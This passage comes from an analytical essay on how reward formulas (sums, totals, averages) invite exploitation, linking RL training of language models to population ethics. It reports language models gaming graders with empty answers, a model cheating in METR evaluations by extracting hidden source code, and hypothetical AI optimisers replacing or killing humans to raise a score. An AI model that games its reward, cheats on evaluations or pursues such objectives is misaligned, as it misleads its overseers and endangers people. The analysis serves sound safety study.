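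They compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that averaged 39.5 on five mathematics benchmarks before this training. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3, but at step 270 the model began to exploit the grader by answering "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The grader reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without taking into account that nothing followed. Checking the final answer on about a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim that summation is a primary cause of this kind of exploitation, citing only this paper. The comparison supports that claim for the early collapse, but the later failure happened under the minimum, because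 the grader rewarded responses that contained no solution.

Scoring each visit by its faintest smile (the minimum) would be an odd rule, because the robot's best plan would be to get one broad smile and then keep quiet.

Padding can pay under an average too. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested several rewards, including

0.4 × (k/n) + 0.6 × y,

where k of the n steps are correct and y is the grader's final verdict, 0 or 1. A solution with one wrong step in four has k/n = 0.75. Adding 16 trivial but correct steps raises this to 0.95 without fixing the mistake. The best accuracy they report, an average of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, came from a reward that used only the final verdict. Training on whether answers were actually correct gave 43.9%.

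All these formulas depend on where one step ends and the next begins, and the model controls that. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) penalised solutions for using more steps than a correct answer needed, and in the later stage of training the model began merging several steps into single paragraphs. A model can get a higher score by splitting steps when they are rewarded or merging them when they are penalised, even if its reasoning stays the same.

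Repetition can also take the form of many guesses. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model learned to name the emotions in its input. The scoring method ignored synonyms, and every extra word improved the chance of a match, so the model produced long lists of emotion words. *AffectGPT-RL* countered this by multiplying the reward by a penalty based on the length of the list.

A more selective approach is to reward only new progress. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above the level reached after any earlier step, so the model gets nothing for losing confidence and regaining it. The same rule would stop the robot from gaining reward by insulting visitors and cheering them up again, because it would reward a smile only if it was broader than all the previous ones. But those rewards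 add up to the intensity of the visitor's broadest smile minus the starting level, so the designer would have replaced the count with a peak.

### When the smiles are the goal

For the bicycle and the mathematics models, the rewarded events were only signs of progress towards another goal. Potential-based shaping works because it can cancel the rewards for those signs and leave the real goal in place. If smiles are the real goal, cancelling the rewards for them leaves the optimiser with nothing to pursue.

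Suppose the robot earns 1 when a smile starts and loses 1 when it ends. Its loop of jokes and insults now earns 0, but so does every other visit in which each smile ends before the visitor leaves, whether there were fifty smiles or none. If the visitor leaves while still smiling, the robot keeps 1, so it should tell its best joke just before the visitor goes. The designer could remove that point by giving the end of every visit the same potential, as the theorem requires, but then the robot would earn 0 whatever it did.

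Adding a potential to the count doesn't help either, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, and under a count that policy is the loop.

Forbidding loops wouldn't make sense either, because the clinic wants some of them. A visitor who laughs at a joke, calms down and laughs at the next one has also gone round a loop. This case differs from the insulting robot's in what happens between the smiles, which a count leaves out.

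Teatreneu, a comedy club in Barcelona, charged spectators for each laugh. According to Chortle's *The comedy club that charges by the laugh* (2014), tablets on the backs of the seats used face-recognition software to log each spectator's laughs. A laugh cost €0.30, with a cap of €24 after 80 laughs, and anyone who never laughed paid nothing. Concrete Playground's *Comedy Theatre Charges Audiences ‘Per Laugh’ Using Facial Recognition Tech* reports that even a smile triggered a charge. The club had been losing audiences after the government raised the tax on theatre tickets from 8 to 21 percent, a change described in The Independent's *The comedy club using facial recognition software to charge per laugh*.

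At this price, two chuckles bring in twice as much as one long fit of laughter. A comedian who shared the takings would earn more from quick one-liners than from a story that builds slowly to a single big laugh. Spectators have the opposite incentive, to keep a straight face or run their laughs together. The cap limits both effects. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Comedy Club Charges By the Laugh* points out that laughs beyond the cap are free. A spectator who laughs every 45 seconds reaches it by the end of an hour-long show.

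The club claimed to earn an average of €6 more per person. Concrete Playground traces that figure, and a 35% rise in audiences, to a promotional video for the scheme, which the club devised with an advertising agency. Chortle adds that press coverage of the experiment had drawn larger audiences. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the pricing rule's effect, and they don't show whether any comedian changed their act.

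The cap also makes the eighty-first laugh worthless to the club, whether it comes from a gimmick or from the best joke of the night. Timing the laughter instead of counting laughs would remove the reward for splitting without needing a cap, because two minutes of laughter would cost the same in one burst as in twenty. Video sites made a similar change when they moved from counting views to measuring watch time.

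## Totals: rewarding more and cheaper smilers

When the reward is a total, the robot gains nothing by interrupting a smile, because the pieces never add up to more than the whole. It does gain by getting someone else to smile as well. In the clinic, it might wait for a second visitor before telling the joke. An optimiser powerful enough to create new beings can use its resources either to create more of them or to give each one a broader smile.

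### What another smiler costs

Suppose such an optimiser has R units of a resource, such as energy. Keeping one being in existence takes k units, even if it never smiles. Using x more units on it produces a smile of intensity √x. The extra units needed therefore rise with the square of the intensity, so an intensity of 1 takes 1 unit, 2 takes 4 and 3 takes 9. Everyone smiles for the same length of time, so the calculation leaves time out, and the intensity scale has no upper limit.

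The optimiser should spend the same amount on each being, because a unit adds most to the smile of whoever is smiling least. It can then afford R/(k + x) beings, and the total is

T = R√x ÷ (k + x).

The best x is the one that makes smiling cheapest. A being that smiles at intensity √x costs k + x, so each unit of intensity costs

(k + x) ÷ √x = k/√x + √x.

The first term, k/√x, is the being's upkeep per unit of smile, which falls as the smile broadens. The second, √x, is the resources used on smiling per unit of smile, which rises. Their product is always k. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the optimiser uses the fewest resources per unit of smile when k/√x = √x, which means x = k. It should use as much on making each being smile as on keeping it in existence. It then has R/(2k) beings at intensity √k, and the total is R/(2√k).

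With R = 1,000, the best population depends on k as follows:

| Cost of existence (k) | Beings | Intensity of each smile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000,000 | 0.01 | 50,000 |

Whenever k, the amount of resources a being needs to exist, falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the best population has a hundred times as many beings, each smiling a tenth as intensely. The total rises tenfold, and it grows without limit as k approaches zero.

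For any particular k, though, there can be too many beings. At k = 1, a single being with all the resources would smile at about 31.6. With 999 beings, almost everything goes on upkeep, each smiles at about 0.03, and the total is again about 31.6. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* quoted in course notes from Pomona College (2021), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that utilitarians should want the population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, rather than to the point where average happiness is highest. In the model, that product is highest with 500 beings, and the average is highest with one.

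The optimiser may also have to choose between kinds of being. Suppose it takes 1 unit to keep a human in existence and 0.01 to keep an artificial substitute, and both need the same x for the same smile. Two units will support either one human smiling at 1 or 100 substitutes smiling at 0.1 each, for a total of 10. The optimiser therefore does best to devote nothing to humans, even though its reward doesn't penalise their existence.

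### Quintillions of mannequins

Yudkowsky made an early version of this point in his mannequin objection of May 2003. He gave no formula, but his prediction of quintillions of smilers follows only if each additional smiler raises the score and a mannequin takes far fewer resources to make than a person.

Hibbard's reply, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), quotes him as adding that the plan would appear to work while the machine was physically unable to replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight. In the model, k is the least amount of resources the optimiser needs to make a smiler. While that smiler is a human, the optimiser raises the total by looking after humans. Once it can make another kind of smiler with fewer resources, the same reward favours replacing humans, so good behaviour before then is poor evidence of how the optimiser will behave afterwards.

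The mannequins needn't smile faintly. The table above assumes that a smile of a given intensity takes the same resources on any face, but a smaller body could need fewer resources both to exist and to smile. If both requirements fall to a hundredth of what they were at k = 1, the optimiser can support 50,000 beings at intensity 1, for a total of 50,000. Smiles become fainter only if the resources needed to exist fall by a larger proportion than those needed to smile.

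Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would associate happiness with family, food and freedom. This raises k in the model, because a being with a family and a home takes far more resources than a mannequin. If the machine learned the association as he expected, that would rule out the mannequins. But it doesn't settle how many happy families there should be, and a machine that maximised their total happiness would still have a reason to create more of them at the expense of those already there.

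### When one being takes everything

Large populations score well in this model because each increase in a smile's intensity takes more resources than the last. If intensity is x² instead, a being's second unit raises its intensity by 3, its third by 5 and its fourth by 7, so the next unit always adds most when it goes to the being that already has the most. With R = 1,000 and k = 1, a single being receives 999 units and smiles with an intensity of 998,001. The total would be 498,002 for two beings sharing the resources equally, and only 500 for 500 beings doing the same.

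The optimiser switches from many beings to one when intensity rises in direct proportion to the resources used. If intensity is x, then n beings have a total of R − nk, and one being gives a slightly higher total than several because each additional being needs another k in upkeep. An upper limit on intensity makes many beings the best choice again. On the earlier scale of 0 to 10, a being whose intensity is x² reaches the maximum after about 3.2 units, and the optimiser does best with 240 beings, all smiling at 10.

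The being that takes everything resembles the utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The kind of utilitarianism he was criticising judges actions by the total well-being, or utility, they produce. A utility monster gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so the theory appears to require sacrificing everyone else to it. The essay *Building a better utility monster* describes it as a creature with increasing marginal utility of wealth, meaning that each additional unit does it more good than the last, as in the x² case. In the model, however, all the beings are alike, so the total is the same whichever one becomes the monster.

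Derek Parfit, whose work shaped modern population ethics, thought the utility monster was a poor test of a moral principle. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), he argued that for the total to be highest when one being has everything, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's, and that nobody can imagine such a life, even dimly.

Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, argues that a utility monster does not need such a life. It is a monster because of how much its well-being responds to additional resources, whatever level it starts from. For example, suppose ten existing people share 1,000 units of resources. Nine of them get well-being of √x from x units, and the tenth gets 10√x. Total well-being is highest when the tenth person receives about 917 units and each of the others receives about 9.2. The tenth person's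 well-being is then about 303, and everyone else's is about 3. Now suppose an incurable illness lowers the tenth person's well-being by 310, however much they receive. The same division still maximises the total, although the "monster" is now the worst-off person, at about −7.

Ponthiere counts someone as a monster when the others' share falls to a small enough fraction, S, of an equal share. He leaves the choice of S open as an ethical question. In the example an equal share is 100 units, so S is about 0.09. He also extends the idea to groups. Under utilitarianism, large numbers of long-lived people could together take almost everything if they lived enough longer than everyone else, because a longer life makes well-being more responsive to resources.

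The illness also makes the monster more sympathetic. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell suggests that our intuitions may reverse if the monster starts out in massive suffering, because giving it nearly everything then begins to look like helping the person in greatest need. This is a good reason to doubt that Nozick's example refutes utilitarianism by itself. But it doesn't make a total of smiles any safer as a reward, because in the x² case the optimiser would give everything to one being even if that being was already smiling and everyone else was in pain.

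### From A to Z

Parfit thought he had found a utility monster that people could imagine, one whose enormous total comes from the number of lives instead of the quality of one life. According to the Repugnant Conclusion, for ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living that would be better, if other things are equal. Parfit called the first outcome A and the second Z. He imagined the people in Z as never suffering but having little in their lives except "muzak and potatoes". Similarly, he observed that the greatest mass of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles that each contain a single drop.

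The conclusion follows immediately from the Total Principle, which ranks outcomes by their total happiness, or by the total of whatever makes life worth living. If that were the only route to it, anyone who disliked the conclusion could simply drop the principle. But Parfit showed that it is also hard to avoid for people who never think in totals. His argument begins with a smaller step, from A to an outcome B with twice as many people who are all somewhat worse off. These numbers are only illustrative:

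| Outcome | People and their well-being | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | The same 100 at 10, and another 100 at 5 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| Divided B | Two separate groups of 100, all at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |
| B | One group of 200, all at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

1. **A+ is not worse than A.** The additional people have lives well worth living, and their existence is bad for nobody. Parfit placed them across the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, so that the inequality between the groups would not be an injustice. He did not claim that A+ is better than A.
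2. **Divided B is better than A+.** The worse-off group gains 3 each, the better-off group loses 2 each, and everyone ends up equal. To deny this, we would have to think that the loss to the best-off people matters more than the larger gain to the worst-off.
3. **B is exactly as good as Divided B.** The only change is that someone has crossed the ocean.
4. **Therefore, B is not worse than A.** B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A.

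Most people believe that B *is* worse than A, so they have to give up at least one of their beliefs. Parfit called this the Mere Addition Paradox. Similar steps, with more people at a lower level each time, lead from B towards Z.

The first premise is the easiest to reject. Some people think the inequality in A+ makes it worse than A, even though nobody caused that inequality. Parfit accepted that this avoids the paradox, but only if we find A+ worse when we compare it only with A, because the conflict between the beliefs alone is an equally good reason to drop any of them. He found it hard to believe that it would have been better if the additional people had never lived.

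The resource model arrives at a large population differently from Parfit. He compares outcomes without considering the resources they require, while the optimiser looks for the best outcome within a budget. Parfit acknowledged that people could not produce Z in practice because the world's resources are limited. Many resources go on bringing a life up to the level at which it starts to be worth living, and those add nothing to total happiness. In the model, k represents these resources. At k = 1, the optimiser stops adding people at 500, with smiles well above zero.

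Parfit didn't think the impossibility of producing Z rescued the Total Principle. He compared it with the view that only the relief of suffering matters, which makes the painless destruction of all life on Earth the best outcome. Someone who found that outcome terrible could not defend the view by saying that nobody can bring it about. This is a fair way to test a moral principle, but what an optimiser can bring about does matter when judging its reward. The upkeep that Parfit described is a limit, but better technology can lower it. A crowd of faint smilers will exceed the total of any small population of broad smilers once k is low enough.

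### Accepting the conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of dealing with the problem, the last of which is to accept the conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) accepts it fully. Its main argument replaces Parfit's first step with one that is harder to reject. In world A, one million people have a well-being of 100. In A+, the same people are at 101, and another 99 million are at 1. In Z, all 100 million are at 3. Total well-being is 100 million in A, 200 million in A+ and 300 million in Z.

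Huemer argues that A+ is better than A because the original people all gain and the newcomers would rather have a slightly good life than none. Z is better than A+ because it has the same people with a higher total, a higher average and complete equality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

This also closes a gap in the argument from A to Z. Parfit claimed only that A+ is not worse than A, so the two might still be impossible to rank precisely. Since everybody in A benefits from the move to A+, Huemer can claim that A+ is better. Opponents most often attack this step, for instance by holding that a life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds some critical level above zero. Rejecting the last step instead means allowing someone to prefer Z to A+, A+ to A and A to Z. A trader could then lead this person around the cycle repeatedly, charging a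 small fee for each swap.

Huemer also explains why the conclusion might seem repugnant even if it is true. We may compare the worlds by which one we would prefer to live in, and so ignore how many people each contains. Large numbers all feel much the same to us, and we underestimate how small amounts build up. If we could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick. We may also picture a life barely worth living as worse than it is. These errors are plausible, but they only weaken the evidence against the conclusion. The case for it still depends on the argument from A to Z and others like it.

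One of those other arguments defends the arithmetic behind a total. In Huemer's example, watching a music video raises your well-being by 10 for five minutes, and so does eating a cucumber sandwich. If neither pleasure affects the other, Huemer argues, having them one after the other is as good as having them together, so ten minutes at 10 is as good as five minutes at 20. He also argues that it is as good for Sue to watch the video while Mary eats the sandwich as for Sue to do both. Intensity, duration and the number of people can therefore substitute for one another, as they do in the formula for total smiling. The argument works better for well-being than for smiles, because Huemer can stipulate that two pleasures add up to 20, but hearing two jokes at once doesn't make a smile twice as broad.

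Torbjörn Tännsjö, another defender of the conclusion, tries to remove the repugnance by changing the example. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), he suggests imagining A as ten billion happy people who use up all the available resources and are the last to live on Earth. In Z, life continues for millions of years, with vastly more people whose lives are poorer but still worth living. In another example, A consists of ten billion blissful blue whales, each gaining 1,000 units of happiness over its lifetime. The people in Z are much like us, and their sleep, worries and pleasures leave them with a balance of 1. Many readers will find Z less repugnant in these cases. But Tännsjö concedes that the conclusion would be false if there were even one world A that no version of Z could be better than, and pleasant examples can't rule that out.

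Both writers think that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) makes much weaker claims. Its 29 signatories, who include Tännsjö, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the conclusion following from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties also matter and may be decisive. The statement neither endorses nor opposes the conclusion, and it allows that avoiding it may count in a theory's favour. It also quotes Parfit's later view that he had been mistaken to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible.

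The signatories reached this agreement for different reasons. Some distrust intuitions about huge numbers, and others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning. A third reason is that the enormous population may be impossible, so a theory that implies the conclusion may never recommend anything repugnant in practice. That would not reassure someone choosing a reward for a powerful optimiser, since the resource model becomes troubling precisely when huge populations require few resources. But the statement is about which theories of value deserve to be taken seriously, and a person could agree with all three points and still refuse to give a machine a total to maximise.

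### A faint smile and a life worth living

Parfit defined Z so that everyone in it has a life worth living, if only just. The smile model doesn't guarantee this. It scores an unsmiling face as zero, but an unsmiling face is little evidence of whether a life is going well, and a being can smile faintly while in pain.

Suppose the model also gives every being a constant ache that never shows on its face and lowers its well-being by 0.2, measured in the same units as its smile. At k = 1, the 500 beings smile at 1, so each has a well-being of 0.8 and the total is 400. At k = 0.01, the 50,000 beings smile at 0.1, so each has a well-being of −0.1 and the total is −5,000, even though the optimiser's score has risen from 500 to 5,000. If the score had included the ache, the best choice at k = 0.01 would have been about 5,280 beings smiling at 0.42, with a total well-being of about 1,180.

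Huemer's argument can't justify creating this crowd, because it requires the added beings to be better off existing than not, and these would be better off not existing. He also warns that it is easy to mistake a life slightly below zero for one slightly above it. When each being takes few resources, rewarding the total pushes an optimiser towards very faint smiles, where an error that small can reverse the judgement on every life it creates.

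Mannequins also fall outside the argument because they have no experiences and therefore no well-being, so a galaxy full of them isn't a version of Z. A person can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still think that replacing people with mannequins would destroy everything of value. Designers can try to prevent this by putting only humans on the roster. Economists often do something similar when they judge possible futures by human welfare alone, as Growiec and Prettner (2026) do for advanced AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*. If the system can recognise humans reliably, a human-only roster makes mannequins worthless to the optimiser, but the total still rewards adding humans who smile a little.

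Parfit's conclusion also applies only "if other things are equal", so it doesn't cover cases where reaching the larger population involves wrongs such as injustice. Tännsjö similarly thinks we ought to bring about the better of two worlds, provided we can do so without wrongs such as killing innocent beings or breaking promises. A reward equal to total smiling has no such condition. In the earlier example, where two units could support either one human or 100 substitutes, the optimiser scored higher by letting the human die.

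## Averages: rewarding the removal of low scorers

Rewarding the average smile gives the optimiser a reason to remove people who smile faintly, though no reason to create large numbers of them.

Suppose n beings have an average score of A, so their scores add up to nA. If the optimiser removes a being with score s, the scores of the other n − 1 add up to nA − s. The change in the average is

(nA − s) ÷ (n − 1) − A = (A − s) ÷ (n − 1).

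Since n − 1 is positive, the average rises exactly when s is less than A. Three people with scores of 9, 8 and 2 have an average of 6.33. Removing the person who scored 2 raises the average to 8.5. The person who scored 8 was above the old average but is below the new one, so removing them as well raises it to 9.

Unless everyone has the same score, the lowest scorer is below average, so removing that person raises the average. Repeating this keeps raising the average until everyone left is tied for the highest score. The average can therefore rise to the best score in the original group without anybody smiling more.

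### From one being to none

This calculation assumes that the survivors' scores stay the same. In the resource model, where a being needs k units to exist and smiles at √x if it gets x more, each removal also frees resources for the others. If n beings share R units equally, each smiles at √(R/n − k), which is also the average. With R = 1,000 and k = 1, the average is 1 for 500 beings, 9.9 for ten, 22.3 for two and 31.6 for one. Whenever R is larger than k, the optimiser does best with a single being.

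Removing a being with an above-average score can also raise the average, if it lets the others smile more. If each of the others gains g, the average changes by (A − s) ÷ (n − 1) + g. Removing the person at 9 from the group of three therefore raises the average if the other two each gain more than 1.33.

When nobody is left, the average is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so a programmer has to decide what the software returns. If it returns 0, an empty world scores higher than any world with a negative average. If the software instead measures the share of people who are unhappy and returns 0 when there are no people, an empty world gets a perfect score.

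*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) quotes a similar case from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a machine with the goal of making all people happy kills everyone, because "with zero people around all of them are happy". This goal is a statement about all people, not strictly an average, and such a statement is automatically true when there are no people. But it has the same loophole as an average, because neither takes account of anyone who is no longer there.

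Aliman and Kester add a version in which some people survive. A machine told to make all people flourish carries out a secret genocide until the few people left, who know nothing about it, all flourish. They argue that such a goal counts only the mental states of future people, not how people today feel when they imagine the plan. They propose that society instead judge the whole change, including the starting point and the action as well as the outcome. Applying this to Parfit's worlds, they say that people in a world like Z might find it repugnant to prefer A, because getting from Z to A could involve a genocide.

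Having the judges assess the whole change would rule out the secret genocide if they knew about it. But the machine would still need a rule for combining their judgements, and averaging over whichever judges are alive would give it a reason to remove the ones who object.

### Four denominators

Whether an average rewards killing depends on what the designer divides by. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal would smile steadily at 9, 8 and 2 for ten hours. After five hours, the optimiser can do nothing, kill Cal, or create Dee, who would smile at 5 until the end.

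| Denominator | No change | Cal dies halfway | Dee joins halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at each moment (then averaged over the ten hours) | 6.33 | 7.42 | 6.17 |
| All lives, including finished ones | 63.3 | 60 | 53.8 |
| Person-hours | 6.33 | 7.2 | 6.14 |
| A fixed roster of the first three, with the dead at zero | 6.33 | 6 | 6.33 |

The whole-life scores are larger because they add up each person's smiling over all their hours. Dividing by the people alive at each moment, or by person-hours, rewards killing Cal, while dividing by all lives, or by a fixed roster, penalises it. Every denominator except the fixed roster also penalises creating Dee, even though she would smile for her whole life.

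Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, made this point about moral theories. He distinguished six kinds of average utilitarianism, depending on whether a theory adds or averages across people, whether it adds or averages across time, and which it does first. He argued against averaging over the people alive at each moment by imagining a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best anyone does today is 10. If one person enjoys only 900, the theory requires killing them, even though they are ninety times as happy as the happiest person today.

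Averaging over all lives avoids this, because people who die still count in the average, and dying early only reduces the happiness in their lives. But this theory has an unattractive implication about births. Hurka imagines that lives so far have contained an average of 100,000 units of happiness. The climate then changes so that there is no more winter, and as a result all future lives will contain 90,000. The theory requires people to stop having children and let humanity die out. It also makes the value of a birth depend on the distant past, so a machine following it would need to estimate how happy people were in ancient Egypt.

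Hurka also considers two theories that average across both people and time. If people have enjoyed 1,000 units a year up to now and will enjoy 900 from now on, both theories favour having no future. An average over person-hours does too, since every hour lived at the lower rate pulls it down. This resembles the learning system that ends its own run after its best reward. Killing people and preventing births both remove lower-scoring hours from the denominator, so an optimiser of such an average has a reason to do either.

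Hurka names seven writers, including Robert Nozick and Peter Singer, who had objected that average utilitarianism requires killing people who are less happy than average. His distinction shows that the objection applies only to some versions. But "all lives" has to include those already under way, because if the average covers only people alive from tomorrow, killing someone tonight excludes them from it. In the example, killing Cal before the ten hours began would raise the average per life from 63.3 to 85. A return normally covers only what happens after the run starts, so a designer who wants earlier lives to count has to add them.

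With the fixed roster, killing Cal at the start lowers the average from 6.33 to (9 + 8 + 0) ÷ 3 = 5.67. Killing him can still raise the average if it frees enough resources for Ann and Ben to gain more than 1 each, just as it would raise a total. It can also raise the average if the rest of Cal's life would score below zero. Hibbard's condition that the dead be scored at the lowest possible value was meant to prevent this.

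### Three objectives for a powerful AI

In their study of advanced AI, Growiec and Prettner compare three objectives that a machine might pursue after taking over the important decisions from people. It could maximise total utility, average utility or the position of the worst-off person. They write all three as special cases of one formula. Leaving out discounting and the risk of extinction, the amount to maximise at each moment is

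N^ν × u((Σᵢ cᵢ^μ)^(1/μ)).

N is the number of people, cᵢ is the consumption of person i, and u converts consumption into utility. The exponent ν (nu) sets how much population size matters, and μ (mu) sets how much inequality matters. The total has μ = 1 and ν = 1, the average has μ = 1 and ν = 0, and the worst-off objective has ν = 0 with μ going to minus infinity.

Growiec and Prettner expect an AI that maximises total welfare to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. They expect one that maximises average welfare to prefer a small population, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". An AI that maximises the welfare of the worst-off would redistribute consumption until everyone had the same amount. They think these differences matter most when the AI is powerful enough to redistribute freely and control the size of the population.

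Their claim about averages is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula. With μ = 1 and ν = 0, the formula becomes u(C), where C is total consumption, so 1,000 units score the same whether one person or a thousand people consume them. The preference for fewer people appears only if utility depends on consumption per person. For example, if u is the square root of consumption per person, one person consuming all 1,000 units has a utility of 31.6, while a thousand people consuming 1 unit each have an average utility of 1.

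How far the AI would go also depends on whom the average counts. Growiec and Prettner describe an average over the people alive at each moment, so killing people can raise it. An average over all lives would still favour birth control, but killing anyone whose remaining life was worth living would lower it.

They don't discuss removal under the worst-off objective, where the incentive can be even stronger. Removing the person at 2 from the group of 9, 8 and 2 raises the lowest score from 2 to 8, while the average rises only from 6.33 to 8.5. Redistribution doesn't eliminate this incentive. If N people share 1,000 units equally, the worst-off person has 1,000 ÷ N, which is largest when N is 1.

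### Failures that drop out of the record

An average can also rise without anyone dying if the low scorers go unrecorded. Suppose officials judge a school by its average test score. Ninety pupils average 70 and ten average 30, so the overall average is 66. If those ten stay home on test day, the average rises to 70, although nobody has learned anything.

A surgeon judged by death rates has a similar incentive. If one of 80 routine patients and four of 20 very sick patients die, the death rate is 5%. The surgeon can reduce it to 1.25% by refusing all the very sick patients, even if more of them die without an operation. Giving absent pupils a score of zero would remove the school's incentive. Refused patients are harder to count, because somebody has to decide which surgeon's record they belong on.

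People who evaluate AI models face a similar choice about runs in which a model cheats. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, completing four honestly, failing two and cheating on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluators discard the four cheating runs, the rate is four out of six, or 67%. Discarding these runs therefore helps a model that cheats mostly on tasks it could not do honestly.

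METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

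| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A time horizon estimate also depends on how low scorers are treated, although it isn't an average. METR's standard practice is to count cheating runs as failures, which keeps them in the record, just as a fixed roster keeps people who have died. Discarding them makes the estimate about six times as long. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Nothing in its account suggests that the model cheated to have runs discarded, so this is evidence of how sensitive the measurement is, not of what the model was trying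 to do.

### Diluting a penalty

An average can also rise when something is added, because dividing a negative sum by a larger number brings the result closer to zero. This has caused problems in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models to reason.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program typically gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (how spread out the rewards are). Training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The standard version also averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token gets the advantage divided by the answer's length.

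Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Each token gets −0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so training discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly. This makes long wrong answers harder to get rid of, even though they earn no more reward than short ones, since both score 0. Among right answers, short ones get the strongest encouragement per token.

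Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Researchers had often taken the growing length of answers during training as a sign that a model was learning to reason and check its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that dividing by length could explain part of the growth. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. In a comparison on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test questions substantially shorter.

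They also found the division by length in five open-source programs for PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect that it came from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Dividing by length is harmless there because programmers pack the text into blocks of equal length, which makes the divisor a constant. In reinforcement learning, the model determines how long its answers are, so the divisor varies.

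Other researchers have found the same pattern. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on right answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. But the division by length may not be the only cause. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation also made answers longer, and traced the effect to the penalties on wrong answers. Since Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, its results don't show how much each contributed.

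The same division can also make answers shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) think it has little effect in GRPO, because the updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance. They studied a related method, GSPO, which limits how far each update can go by discarding some answers altogether. In practice it discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the preference for short right answers dominates. Multiplying each answer's contribution by its length cancels the division. With this change, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611, and its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 41.3%. A larger model's answers grew from 6,757 tokens to 11,014.

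Another option is to average over all the tokens in the group, but then longer answers get more weight. If two right answers have 100 tokens each and two wrong ones have 300 each, the wrong answers supply 600 of the 800 tokens and have three times as much influence. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, average the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weight the two averages by the number of answers in each set. They compared this with the two simpler rules in four combinations of model and training data. Their rule had the highest final accuracy in three of the four but the highest peak accuracy during training in only two, so the improvement is less consistent than their abstract suggests.

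*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes these distortions to how methods like GRPO normalise and combine the numbers, not to the use of rewards that a program can check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that do not divide by length.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

Dilution also leads to one of the main objections to average utilitarianism. Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 10, and the only choice is between adding one person with a life so bad it scores −10 and adding 100 people with good lives at 5.

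| Choice | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Add one person at −10 | 990 | 9.8 |
| Add 100 people at 5 | 1,500 | 7.5 |

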